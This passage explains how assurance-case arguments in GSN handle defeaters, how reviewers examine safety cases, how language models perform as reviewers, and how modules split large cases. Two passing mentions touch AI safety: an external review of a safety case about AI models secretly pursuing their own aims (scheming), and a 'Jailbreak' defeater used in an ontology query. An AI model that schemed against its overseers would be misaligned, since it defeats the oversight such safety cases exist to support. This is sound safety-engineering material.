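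The challenge targets Sn3, the results of the analysis. It damages the claims that rest on those results and may damage G.TIM. The engineer finds that the tests still support the claim at G.TIM, with time to spare. The engineer could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair, or replace the damaged part with a different kind of argument. Kelly and McDermid think rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool is probably best.

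A repair can cause new damage, so the engineer has to trace its effects as well. Here, tracing them reveals an assumption that the instruction times used in the analysis are correct, which the new analysis must preserve. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would revise the claim of 2.7 seconds and make Sn3 refer to the new results, but would not need to change G.TIM.

In other cases the engineer might weaken the claim, find more evidence or restrict the context. The owner of the press could, for example, limit its use to trained operators. Kelly and McDermid found that engineers need software to follow the process for all but the simplest arguments.

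### How independent support limits the damage

In the reactor example, the objection does not defeat G.TIM because the tests could establish that goal without the analysis. Kelly and McDermid call an argument diverse when each of several lines of support would be enough alone. The engineer can then stop tracing at the goal those lines support, as long as the objection leaves one of them intact. That goal and the goals above it still have less support than before.

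The press argument has no such protection under G3, because G3 depends on both the cage (G8) and the automatic halt (G9). If the author added a second inspector's report that could establish G10 without Sn11, a defect in Sn11 would weaken G10 without defeating it, and the author might not need to revise G8, G3 or G1. The second report would not help if both inspectors had relied on the same faulty checklist, because one objection would then defeat both reports.

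A safety margin can also keep an error in one claim from undermining the goal above it. Kelly and McDermid compare the margin to a car's crumple zone, because a claim that is stronger than the goal requires can weaken somewhat and still support it. In the reactor example, a rise from 2.7 to 2.9 seconds is harmless when the limit is 5. But until the analysis has been rerun, the engineer does not know how large the error is, so the margin gives little reassurance and the tests are better protection.

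GSN has no symbol for diverse support. Authors should say in the strategy or the accompanying text whether one line of support would be enough alone, so that later engineers don't have to guess.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

In Kelly and McDermid's method, developers respond when events challenge the argument. In Assurance 2.0, they are supposed to look for challenges while they build the case. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, are concerned that people checking an argument in favour of a system are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what they already believe. Searching for defeaters is one way to counter this bias.

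Bloomfield and Rushby give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. If investigation shows that a defeater is false, they call it refuted and assess the claim it targeted as if the defeater were absent. If the defeater is true, or nobody has investigated it yet, the claim becomes unsupported. When the target is an inference or an item of evidence, the claim above it becomes unsupported.

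If any supporting claim is false or unsupported, the claim above it becomes unsupported. Even a false supporting claim does not make the claim above it false. Concluding that it does would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because "A implies B" does not imply "not A implies not B". In the press argument, if no cage surrounds the drive belts, G8 is false. But G3, the claim that operators' hands are safe from the machinery, might still be true because a light curtain stops the press whenever a hand comes near.

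Software can apply these rules without an expert, as a prototype tool called Clarissa does. The rules are stricter than SCSC's approach. In SCSC's small example, an expert decided that G1 was still valid after losing one of its three supporting goals. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, G1 would be unsupported until someone resolved the defeater or rewrote the argument so that it no longer needed the lost goal. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an objection. But one open defeater anywhere can make the top claim unsupported, so the top claim's value does not distinguish a trivial doubt from a disastrous one.

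Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater exact if it is the precise negation of its target, and treat it differently from other defeaters. Exactly one of the two is true, so refuting an exact defeater establishes its target. The exact defeater of G8 is "It is not the case that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts." "The cage leaves one belt exposed" is not exact, because refuting it would not establish G8. The cage might leave the motor exposed instead. Claims are in ordinary language, so the tool cannot reliably recognise a negation and the user has to mark it.

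Exact defeaters let an author argue by elimination. The author attaches "the system is unsafe" to the top claim, divides it into the ways the system might be unsafe, and refutes each one. For example, the software might crash with a runtime error, which an automatic analysis of the code could rule out. The author still has to show that the list of ways is complete, as with the list of hazards in the press argument.

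When developers investigate a defeater and confirm it, they have to change the argument, and sometimes the system. They can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment for later reviewers. The comment may be hard to understand once the original mistake is gone from the argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby want a written explanation of the problem and its solution.

### Accepting a residual doubt

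Developers cannot resolve every defeater. A system may be able to withstand two faults at once, and experience may show that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers accept such a defeater as a residual doubt if its risk, meaning its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could cause, is low enough. They sort these doubts into three levels:

- **Significant:** the doubt exceeds the acceptable threshold of risk alone. The developers have to eliminate or reduce it and may not simply accept it.
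- **Minor:** each doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. Ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.
- **Negligible:** even all the doubts of this kind together are below the threshold.

The middle level matters because people usually accept doubts one at a time. For example, a program that analyses code may issue hundreds of warnings, which human reviewers dismiss as false alarms. Each dismissal may carry little risk, but if the reviewers often make mistakes, the combined risk could be serious.

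Bloomfield and Rushby also derive a limit on the combined probability of error. Let C be the top claim and ¬C its negation. Then:

P(¬C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Deductiveness doubts are about whether a step's premises could be true and its conclusion false, for example if a third fault occurs. Evidential doubts are about the evidence, and interior doubts are about whether a valid step applies to this system. If none of these doubts is justified, the top claim, C, is true. The probability that C is false is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each doubt is justified. If those probabilities are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, for instance, C has at most a 3.5% chance of being false.

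The limit holds only if the developers have identified every residual doubt, and for many doubts nobody has good figures. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely on expert review for now. They also don't let developers accept an interior doubt that a reasoning step is wrong. The developers have to investigate it.

Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they judge whether an argument is sound. An open defeater makes the top claim unsupported, but it has no effect once the developers accept it as a residual doubt, so reviewers should closely check decisions to accept doubts. In GSN, a challenge left in a finished diagram may represent an accepted doubt, but there is no separate mark for acceptance. Readers therefore need a written record to tell whether the developers accepted the doubt or forgot it.

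New threats may also come to light after a system is in use, and developers may not have time to investigate them all at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore proposes a method for deciding which defeaters to resolve first.

### Records that software can search

If an argument and its objections are stored as data, software can find the target of each objection and trace the links. OMG's Structured Assurance Case Metamodel provides a format for this. It lets an author declare a claim "defeated" or "needsSupport". In SCSC's worked example, "needsSupport" would suit G4, which the experts still considered true although it had lost its support. The format also has links for counter-evidence. In OMG's example, one of these links records that the evidence E3 defeats the claim G9.

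Tools for GSN may not be able to use these links. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) defines GSN as an extension of OMG's format. It appeared two months after Version 3 of the notation but covers only Version 2. It has no Challenges link and forbids marking support or context links as counter-links. A tool that followed it strictly would have to store objections somewhere else.

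*OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that software can reason about. It covers Version 3 of the GSN standard, including challenges. The team went through the standard sentence by sentence and turned it into 468 formal statements and 58 rules. Elements can carry the flags "inDoubt" and "defeated", so a user can search for all the evidence in doubt. Another sample query finds the goals or strategies that the defeater "Jailbreak" affects, but it follows the challenge only to its direct target. Other queries follow chains of SupportedBy links, and combining the two kinds would show how far the objection reaches.

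Some of OntoGSN's rules go further and propagate a verdict. Under one of them, if an assumption is not true, any element that depends on it is not true either. This is too strong for the earlier example of two backup units that share a power supply, where the assumption is false but the claim about the failure rate may still be true. "Unsupported" would be a more accurate label. Users of OntoGSN should treat such results as a list of claims to check.

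Momcilovic and colleagues checked that the ontology was consistent and that it could express their sample queries. They have not shown that it helps engineers maintain real safety cases. The software can find everything that depends on Sn11, but it does not check whether the sentences inside the elements make sense, so it cannot determine whether the inspector did a good job.

### Defeater Cards

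A diagram has little room to record who raised an objection, why it matters or what would reopen it. Defeater Cards, published in June 2026, record this information on a standard form. To design the form, Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and arranged the fields around six questions.

| Part of the card | Fields |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status |
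| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity or potential impact |
| Who? | Automated tools used, people involved and their expertise |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life |
| Where? | Component, operating context |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability of the mitigation, limitations, residual risks |
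| Comments | Notes |

An objection's status can be open, mitigated or residual. Gohar and colleagues suggest first recording the part directly under challenge as the affected claim, then adding other parts as the effects become clear. The trigger field is useful for objections that do not apply yet, such as one that depends on a future change in the law.

The first case study is the drone whose sensors can amplify each other's errors. According to the card, disagreement between the sensors delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. The proposed mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it is not available on every type of drone, and a risk of missing other aircraft remains. The card lists this defeater as open.

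Having all this on one form makes gaps easier to spot. The problem description mentions radar clutter, which restricting the camera's angle would not fix. The trace is also inconsistent, because the card labels the affected claim C3.2, while the paper's text labels it G1.2 and words it slightly differently. A reader can work out that they are meant to be the same claim, but software searching for G1.2 would not find the card.

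The second case study is a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out a computation. The defeater affects the claim that the circuit reliably records the order in which its inputs arrive. In laboratory experiments, the circuit's timing drifted. According to the card, this happened because the designers had derived tolerances from idealised conditions, an assumption the original argument had never stated. After the researchers adjusted the strands and the concentrations, the timing stayed within 5% of the prediction, and the card lists the defeater as mitigated.

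A reviewer might still question that status. The drift appeared when the toeholds, the binding regions at the ends of the strands, were 6 to 7 units long, and the mitigation permits lengths of 5 to 7. The new concentrations may have solved the problem, but the card does not establish this. It also lists remaining risks from temperature, ageing chemicals and errors that build up when several circuits are joined.

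The two studies show that people can fill in the cards for very different systems and that doing so can expose hidden assumptions. Gohar and colleagues did not compare reviewers with and without the cards, and they leave user studies for future work. They suggest trying the cards first where one team develops the system and another maintains it, because the maintainers may have no other way to learn why an objection mattered.

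Filling in so many fields takes time, and a complete card can still mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers document many minor objections and leave out the serious ones to make a case look robust. They suggest extracting defeaters automatically from records of past failures and having outsiders assess the case.

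## How reviewers examine an argument

In 2007 Tim Kelly published a step-by-step method for reviewing assurance arguments, which SCSC adopted in GSN Version 3. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its structure, checks that it is clear enough to judge, and then criticises the reasoning. An audit of the evidence follows.

SCSC recommends reviewing an argument several times during a project. An early review could find a weak strategy before engineers spend months collecting evidence for it. The authority that decides whether to accept the system usually can't approve an unfinished argument, but it can give what SCSC calls a "non-negative" response, meaning it has seen no serious flaws so far. The organisation can also review its own argument. The reviewer should either have kept some distance from the work or be able to imagine being responsible for accepting the system and ask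 what they would find unconvincing.

This kind of challenge also helps counter confirmation bias. Hobbs reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Yuan and Kelly argue in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (2011) that a successful review needs one person to defend the argument and another to attack it, and that too often nobody attacks it.

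### The stages of a review

The stages run from easiest to hardest, and each depends on the ones before it. SCSC's descriptions of the stages suggest the targets below, though SCSC does not sort the findings by target itself. The examples are possible findings about the press argument.

| Stage | What the reviewer can find | Usual target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Elements that do not do their job, such as a strategy that is really a claim | The misused element | S1 reads "Guards fitted" |
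| Well-formedness | Loops, unsupported goals, disconnected fragments, evidence with no clear role | A goal, a solution or a set of links | G9, on tampering with the cage, has no support |
| Expressive sufficiency | Unexplained steps and undefined terms | An inference, or an unclear goal or strategy | G10 does not explain what "adequate" means |
| Criticism and defeat | Weak reasoning and contrary evidence | An inference or a claim | Two protections might interfere with each other |
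| Evidence audit | Missing or untrustworthy evidence, or evidence that does not show what the author says | An item of evidence or its link to a claim | Nobody can find the inspection report Sn11 |

Comprehension should take little effort if the author has used GSN properly, but it can take much longer in a prose safety case.

Well-formedness concerns only the structure, so software can do some of the checking. Faults are usually easy to locate, but a loop has no single faulty element. If G8 supported G10 and G10 supported G8, the reviewer could show that the two links were incompatible without knowing which one the author should remove.

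Some researchers want software to check the reasoning too, which would require authors to write at least part of the argument in formal logic. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon reviewed 20 papers proposing this or other ways of formalising arguments. Few explicitly claimed a benefit, and none supported that claim with substantial evidence. Graydon also warns that formal logic could shut out the managers, operators and engineers who need to read the argument.

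At the third stage, the reviewer checks whether the argument explains enough to be judged. Authors usually know the system better than their reviewers, so they may skip steps that seem obvious to them or use unfamiliar acronyms. The reviewer can ask for a strategy that explains a step, or for context that defines a term, before continuing.

A problem at one stage can produce misleading findings at the next. Suppose a reviewer does not know what "adequate protection features" means in G10 and objects that the inspection report is not enough to support the claim. The objection wastes both the reviewer's and the author's time, because it is resolved once the author explains that "adequate" means the cage has no gap wide enough for a finger, which the report confirms.

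SCSC therefore suggests halting a review when missing information at one stage is likely to cause problems later. This takes judgement, since some gaps are normal early in a project. A reviewer who has already noticed that a deadly hazard is missing from the list should report it at once, even if half the strategies are unclear.

### Six ways an argument can fall short

At the fourth stage, the reviewer asks whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC lists six attributes to consider.

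| Attribute | Question for the reviewer | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the conclusion does the support address? | The claim is about all hazards, but the evidence covers only some of the known ones |
| Dependency | Are separate lines of support really independent? | Two analyses start from the same flawed model of the system |
| Definition | Has the author restricted the claim or evidence too much or too little? | "The system is safe on Tuesdays" |
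| Directness | Does the support address the conclusion itself? | The author cites the manufacturer's quality procedures to show that a particular cage is strong |
| Relevance | Does the support have any bearing on the conclusion? | The author argues that the system is safe because the sky is blue |
| Robustness | Would the conclusion survive a small change in the evidence? | A press must stop within 0.5 seconds, and took 0.49 seconds in a test |

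A small margin can be more convincing than a large one. If an engineer assumed worn brakes and the heaviest possible load, a calculated stopping time of 0.49 seconds might be more reassuring than 0.3 seconds measured on a new press with no load. SCSC makes the same point about pessimistic and optimistic assessments in general.

Independence also comes in degrees. Yuan and Kelly distinguish evidence based on different theories, such as testing a program and analysing its code without running it, from evidence that applies the same theory in different ways, such as a human code review and an automated one. The second kind generally gives weaker protection against a shared error.

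SCSC advises reviewers to be as specific as possible. It says that an author is likely to find "lack of coverage" more useful than a blanket criticism like "insufficient argument". The blanket comment could refer to a problem with any of the six attributes, and each problem needs a different repair. For example, the author may need to add another goal to fix poor coverage, or do a new analysis with a different method to fix dependent evidence.

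Even with the label "lack of coverage", the author cannot tell where the problem is. In the press argument, the label could mean that the hazard list C4 omits a hazard, that a listed hazard has no goal, or that the inspector looked at only three sides of the cage. A better finding would also name the target: "Lack of coverage: Sn11 does not cover the back of the cage, so it does not support G10." If the reviewer leaves out the target, the author may have only a whole-case finding, which is aimed at the whole safety case rather than a named part.

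### Questions that suit the type of argument

Yuan and Kelly describe ten common types of safety argument, such as arguments from testing, redundancy and hazard avoidance, and give reviewers critical questions for each. For an argument that a system is safe because its designers dealt with every identified hazard, the reviewer asks whether the list of hazards is complete, each hazard is described accurately, and the controls are adequate.

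Their most detailed example concerns an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in 2006 during a mission in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The source of the fire was leaked fuel. The safety case had rated a fuel leak as "Improbable", based on records of aircraft in service. Yuan and Kelly list five questions for any argument from historical data and apply them to this one, drawing on the official review of the accident:

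- **Is the source credible?** The incident database might not have included every minor leak.
- **Do other sources agree?** Maintenance staff estimated that leaks were far more frequent than the generic data suggested.
- **Does the figure justify the rating?** Someone might not accept that such a low rate counts as improbable.
- **Is the past a good guide to the future?** An event that has never happened can still happen.
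- **Has anything changed?** Engineers had modified the aircraft for refuelling in flight.

These questions lead to different targets. An incomplete database is a fault in the evidence, whereas the modification weakens the link between accurate old records and a claim about the changed aircraft. Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking the questions might have prevented the accident. They have the benefit of hindsight, though, and a reviewer at the time could have asked them all and accepted poor answers.

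### Auditing the evidence

A GSN diagram only refers to evidence, so a reviewer can't tell from the diagram alone whether the documents exist. In the audit, the reviewer checks that the documents exist and that they support the claims attached to them. If the author claims that engineers have closed every entry in the hazard log, the reviewer checks the log for open entries.

The reviewer also has to decide how far to trust each document. SCSC suggests considering how many mistakes it contains, whether competent people produced and reviewed it, and, if a tool produced it, whether anyone has shown that the tool is reliable. Each mistake a reviewer finds is a reason to suspect more.

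Evidence that the author left out is harder to notice. A safety case may cite ten successful tests and omit an eleventh that failed. SCSC calls considering counter-evidence one of the most difficult parts of developing an argument, because it could be anywhere. A reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to recognize that something is missing or that the cited evidence has another plausible interpretation.

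### When the assessor builds another case

A reviewer who follows the author's argument from top to bottom may come to see the system as the author does. To avoid this, the reviewer can build a separate assurance case around their own concerns and use it to examine the submitted one. In *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023) built part of such a case for a system that starts an emergency reactor shutdown. They had advice from an expert assessor and based the case on documents that two Korean companies had submitted to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

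The companies' argument would have to show that the protection system is adequately safe. Gao and colleagues suggest this argument might have three branches: the requirements lead to a safe system, the manufactured system meets them, and any behaviour outside the requirements is justified. The assessor's case starts with the narrower claim that interactions between the protection system and its surroundings will not degrade the trip function.

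That claim would never be enough to show that the system is safe, and it might not appear anywhere in the companies' argument. But it combines parts of the branch about the requirements and the branch about the manufactured system, so an assessor can follow it to check whether the two branches connect properly. An assessor who checked each branch separately might find nothing wrong with either and miss a problem in how they connect.

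The claim was still too broad for the study, so Gao and colleagues narrowed it to failures in systems that send signals directly to the protection system. They then separated the system's design from its operation and maintenance. Under design, they considered three kinds of failure:

- **Single random failures**, such as a broken valve.
- **Systematic failures** that affect several parts at once, such as those caused by a fire or a design error.
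- **Other failures**, because the regulations that supply the first two categories acknowledge that they are incomplete.

Design and maintenance depend on each other, even when an argument puts them in separate branches. Designers often use several copies of a component so that the others still work if one fails. Gao and colleagues point out that a technician might make the same mistake when calibrating all the equipment, so the copies could fail together. If the design branch relies on the copies being independent and the maintenance branch does not rule out this mistake, the assessor has found a missing connection. In GSN, the assessor could direct the objection at the inference that joins the two branches.

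Gao and colleagues expect different teams to produce different assurance cases even from the same material, so a difference between the two cases is not necessarily a fault. The assessor should look for concerns that the submitted case does not answer and turn each into an objection to a particular part of that case. Gao and colleagues suggest that several small cases, each about one concern, may serve an assessor as well as one large case.

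The study shows that a case of this kind can be built, and the expert confirmed that its starting claim reflects how assessors think. Gao and colleagues present only the assessor's case and report no comparison with a submitted case, so the study does not establish that the method finds more faults.

### How well people find faults

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, contains some of the few figures on how human reviewers perform. Two of the researchers independently read three real safety cases and marked every fallacy (piece of faulty reasoning) that they noticed, then agreed on a final list. The first two cases below concerned European air traffic, and the third a proposed store for radioactive waste in Switzerland.

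| Safety case | Material reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies in total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical distance between aircraft | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Whole European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay waste store | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The final lists contained 45 fallacies. Both reviewers had found only 8 of them (18%). The reviewers also decided that one of the three problems Reviewer A had found in the waste store case was not a fallacy.

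Some of the disagreement in the first case came from how the reviewers counted. The argument repeated one faulty inference many times. Reviewer A marked only the first few instances, while Reviewer B marked them all. But counting that inference as a single fault does not improve the agreement, because it leaves 15 different faults, of which both reviewers found at most two in common. Each reviewer also marked two examples of misleading language, but they marked different ones.

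The recurring problem in that case was evidence that did not support the claim directly above it. For example, the author claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, and gave four supporting statements. Only one concerned validity. The other three stated that various aspects of the training had been specified. All of them could be true without showing that the training would work, so a reviewer should object to the inference, not the statements.

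Both reviewers found what looked like the most serious gap in the airspace case. In one version of the argument, the whole airspace was said to be safe because each region was safe, but nothing covered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. Greenwell and colleagues call this error fallacious composition.

These results suggest that one reviewer is likely to miss a lot, and that two should work separately before they compare findings. Alternatively, each can review a different branch and then criticise the other's work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a team that did this for Google DeepMind's safety case about AI systems that might secretly pursue their own aims. Dividing the branches takes less effort, but two independent readings give a better idea of how much each person missed.

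The study is too small to support a general estimate. It had only two reviewers, who were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and it was meant to collect fallacies, not to measure agreement. Nobody had planted known faults in the arguments, so we can't tell how many both reviewers missed. Their consensus is also the only evidence that the 45 fallacies were real.

Greenwell and colleagues used the results to compile a list of 33 fallacies, grouped by the kind of argument in which they occur. They planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to test whether the list helps reviewers spot faulty arguments, but their paper contains only the plan. Until trials like these provide firm results, advice about how to review a safety case rests mainly on experience.

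### Diagrams and prose

It is not clear whether reviewers find more faults in a diagram than in prose. In the study above, the prose case had the fewest fallacies, but both reviewers also thought it was the most compelling. The study used three cases on different subjects, so its results can't separate the effect of the notation from the quality of the reasoning. Graydon notes that experts disagree about which notation is best.

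In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, a security experiment, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave two groups tasks based on diagrams of possible attacks, with graphical notes about the risks for one group and written notes for the other. Both groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with graphical notes took 23% less time per task on average. Because both groups used diagrams, this is only indirect evidence about replacing prose with GSN. The tasks also tested comprehension, which is easier than noticing that an argument is wrong.

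The best format may depend on the reader. *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) proposes a prose format and a table for people who find diagrams difficult. It cites psychological research in which readers who knew little about a subject benefited from fully explicit text, while readers with more knowledge learned better when they had to fill some gaps. An outside reviewer might therefore prefer the prose, while an experienced engineer might prefer the table. Heavner and Holloway do not claim either format is better overall.

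They also recommend stating each assumption only once, at the highest point where it applies. Repeating an assumption may make an argument seem stronger without adding any support. GSN also makes repetition unnecessary, because goals inherit the assumptions attached to the goals above them.

### Language models as reviewers

Human review is slow. A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) looked for ways to automate part of the work because manual review needs expensive expertise. More recent research uses large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

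In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested four models as reviewers of GSN arguments from four published assurance cases, including cases for a medical infusion pump, a messaging server and software for a self-driving car. Each model applied the first four stages of the GSN review separately. The researchers tried three kinds of instructions and ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

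One researcher rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how informative they were, how free of invented or nonsensical statements, and how useful to the argument's author. A second researcher helped set the rating guidelines. The table gives the average of the three ratings.

| Model | Basic instructions | Step-by-step instructions | Step-by-step instructions with a sample review |
|---|---|---|---|
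| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Detailed instructions made more difference than the choice of model. They told the model to give the label of each faulty element, describe the problem and suggest a solution. With only basic instructions, the models often gave generic advice, much like the blanket criticism that SCSC warns human reviewers against.

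The reviews were more informative than useful. A model can explain an objection in detail without telling the author anything useful. With step-by-step instructions and a sample review, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1 for informativeness at the criticism stage but only 3 for usefulness.

The models were most useful for checking well-formedness, although they still missed some unsupported goals and duplicated labels. They had the most trouble with expressive sufficiency. Many elements of the arguments referred to documents that the researchers could not supply, and the models wrongly reported these references as problems. A human reviewer without the documents should ask for them before deciding that the argument is unclear.

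The models also rated the quality of each safety case, and their ratings agreed about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This matters if a team plans to have a panel of models vote.

These scores measure how good the reviews seemed to one person. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate what share of the faults the models found or how many of the models' objections were wrong. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help human reviewers but can't yet replace them.

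### Whether a model names the right element

A language model may detect a real flaw in an argument but attribute it to the wrong part. In the infusion pump case, two goals had the label G3, although GSN requires unique labels. The first, about giving the patient too much of the drug, had no support, while the second, about giving too little, had some. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked support, which was true only of the first. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the unsupported goal and quoted its wording as well as its label, which removed the ambiguity.

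At the criticism stage, the target can be less clear. DeepSeek-R1 generated an objection that a self-driving system's test logs might not support two goals if the logs did not cover both design and operation. It labeled the objection with the logs' identifier, Sn6.2, but the logs could be accurate and still not be enough to support the goals, so the better targets would be the links from the logs to those goals. Yu and colleagues call this objection a rebuttal, but under the target-based definitions it is an undercutter. It is also conditional, so someone would have to read the logs to find out whether the problem exists.

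Experiments outside safety engineering have used planted faults, so researchers can count the misses. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), researchers gave language models and a rule-based checker the same evidence about claims in research papers. The checker found all 553 planted faults. A language model found 61.8% of them when working directly and 57.7% with a calculator. Neither raised a false alarm on 19 valid examples. A model could also correctly reject a claim but cite a different defect from the one planted, so scoring only the verdicts would have overestimated how well the models locate faults.

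The opposite pattern appears in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), where a language model checked argument diagrams with only three to ten elements. It found nearly all the planted defects, including loops, but also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. When researchers repeated each request three times, the verdict changed for 6.2% of the diagrams. False objections were more common in diagrams with an exception to the argument, partly because the model sometimes mistook a statement that blocked a conclusion for one that supported it. A similar mistake in GSN would be reading a Challenges link as a SupportedBy link.

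Both studies favour ordinary software for faults with exact definitions. A program can list every duplicated label and unsupported goal in a GSN diagram, and will give the same answer each time. Language models are more promising for objections that depend on meaning, which take a person longest to check. One example is the objection that a cage might keep out hands but not fingers.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2025) describes an attempt to automate that check too. The method converts the text of each defeater into numbers and uses classifiers to rate its quality, and it aims to make the ratings less subjective. The researchers applied it to safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Such a rating could help a team decide which defeaters to read first, although a well-written defeater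 can still be false.

None of these studies measures how often a model names the right element in a GSN argument. To find out, researchers could plant faults in known elements and links, then ask people and models to review the argument. They would need to score separately whether each reviewer noticed the fault, whether the reviewer named the correct target, and how many sound parts the reviewer challenged.

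## Modules, interfaces and contracts

The press argument is short enough for one person to write and another to review in an afternoon, but many safety cases are far longer. *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney and Whiteside, 2012) cites a figure of 490 to 660 pages for a typical safety case for a medium-sized North Sea oil platform. Several teams or companies may write different parts, and some may not want to show their work to the others. Authors can manage a case like this by dividing it into modules.

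A module is a self-contained part of an argument with a declared interface, which lists the goals, evidence and context that the module offers to other modules or needs from them. In GSN, every argument belongs to a module, even if there is only one module and nobody has drawn its boundary. A finding about a modular case should name the module as well as the element, because two modules can each have a goal called G1.

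For example, suppose the plant buys the device that stops the press when someone tampers with the safety cage. G9 is the claim that the press will halt safely if this happens. The supplier could write the missing support for G9 as a module called Interlock, and the plant's own argument would become a module called Press.

### Divisions that are not modules

An author who runs out of space can continue a GSN diagram on another page by repeating one element, word for word, at the top of the new diagram. The author can mark both copies with a shaded triangle. This changes only the layout. Neither page lists what it depends on from the other, so a reviewer of the second page still has to read the first to find out which context applies.

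A separate safety report for a subsystem is closer to a module. In the 1990s, British defence standards required the safety case for equipment to include a software safety case, and railway companies later wrote separate cases for trains, stations and track. Such a report may still depend on things it never states. For example, a train operator's argument might depend on the track being in good condition without saying so. A European railway standard from the same period reduced this risk by reserving one of the six parts of a safety case for related safety cases and the conditions they impose. A report that declares all its dependencies this way is effectively a module.

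In their NASA report, Denney and Whiteside proposed hierarchical safety cases, which hide detail without dividing the argument. A reader can collapse a group of connected elements into one box and reopen it. Denney and Whiteside added this feature to AdvoCATE, NASA's editor for assurance cases, and tried it on the safety case for the Swift unmanned aircraft. In one example, they collapsed a computer-generated proof about the aircraft's software into a single item of evidence.

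Opening every box restores the original argument with all its elements and links, but an interface can stay closed to outsiders permanently. Modules also have contracts with each other, while a box only encloses elements that were already there. Denney and Whiteside see the two methods as complementary, since boxes could make a long module easier to read. They wrote that modules could not be nested as boxes can, but Version 3 of GSN lets modules contain other modules.

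Boxes can still mislead a reviewer. In another Swift example, the developers hid two goals they considered unimportant, including the claim that the aircraft's waypoints were properly defined. AdvoCATE also puts assumptions and context inside the box. A reviewer who doubts a closed box should open it and look for the element at fault, because the box itself adds nothing to the argument.

### Aircraft computers with changeable jobs

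Modular safety cases came from a problem in aviation. Aircraft traditionally had separate computers for separate functions, such as navigation and engine control, and this physical separation let engineers analyse the safety of each one largely on its own. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share the same computing resources, and engineers can change which processor runs which function. If 10 functions could each run on any of 4 processors, there would be 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements.

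The usual approach was to write one safety case for a system in a fixed configuration. Bate and Kelly explain in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* that this would cancel the benefit of flexibility, because each new configuration would need a new safety case. Covering every configuration in advance would be too expensive for all but the smallest systems.

In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) proposed dividing the safety case to match the system as far as possible. Engineers who replaced one part of the aircraft's software could then replace the corresponding part of the argument. Kelly borrowed the idea of a contract from software engineering, where it records what one component needs from another and what it provides in return. Programmers can rewrite the inside of a component without affecting the others,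 as long as it still meets its contract.

Safety is harder to divide than software. Two programs may each be safe alone but dangerous together, for instance if one overwrites memory that the other is using. Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, therefore warns that safety is not a "sum of parts" property and that some part of the case has to cover interactions. Dividing the case can also create gaps, because two authors may each assume that the other is dealing with a hazard.

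Modules also suit companies that sell components. The vendor of an operating system cannot write a complete safety case for an aircraft it has never seen. Some vendors instead sold "certification packs" of raw evidence, which Kelly compares to a builder giving a house buyer the materials and asking them to build the house. A module would supply the claims, argument and evidence already joined together, though the buyer would still have to check that it fits the rest of the safety case.

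### How GSN links modules

To use a goal from another module, an author adds an away goal, which repeats the original goal's wording and names its module. The original goal's author must first make that goal public and mark it with a small module symbol. Away solutions and away contexts refer to another module's evidence and context in the same way.

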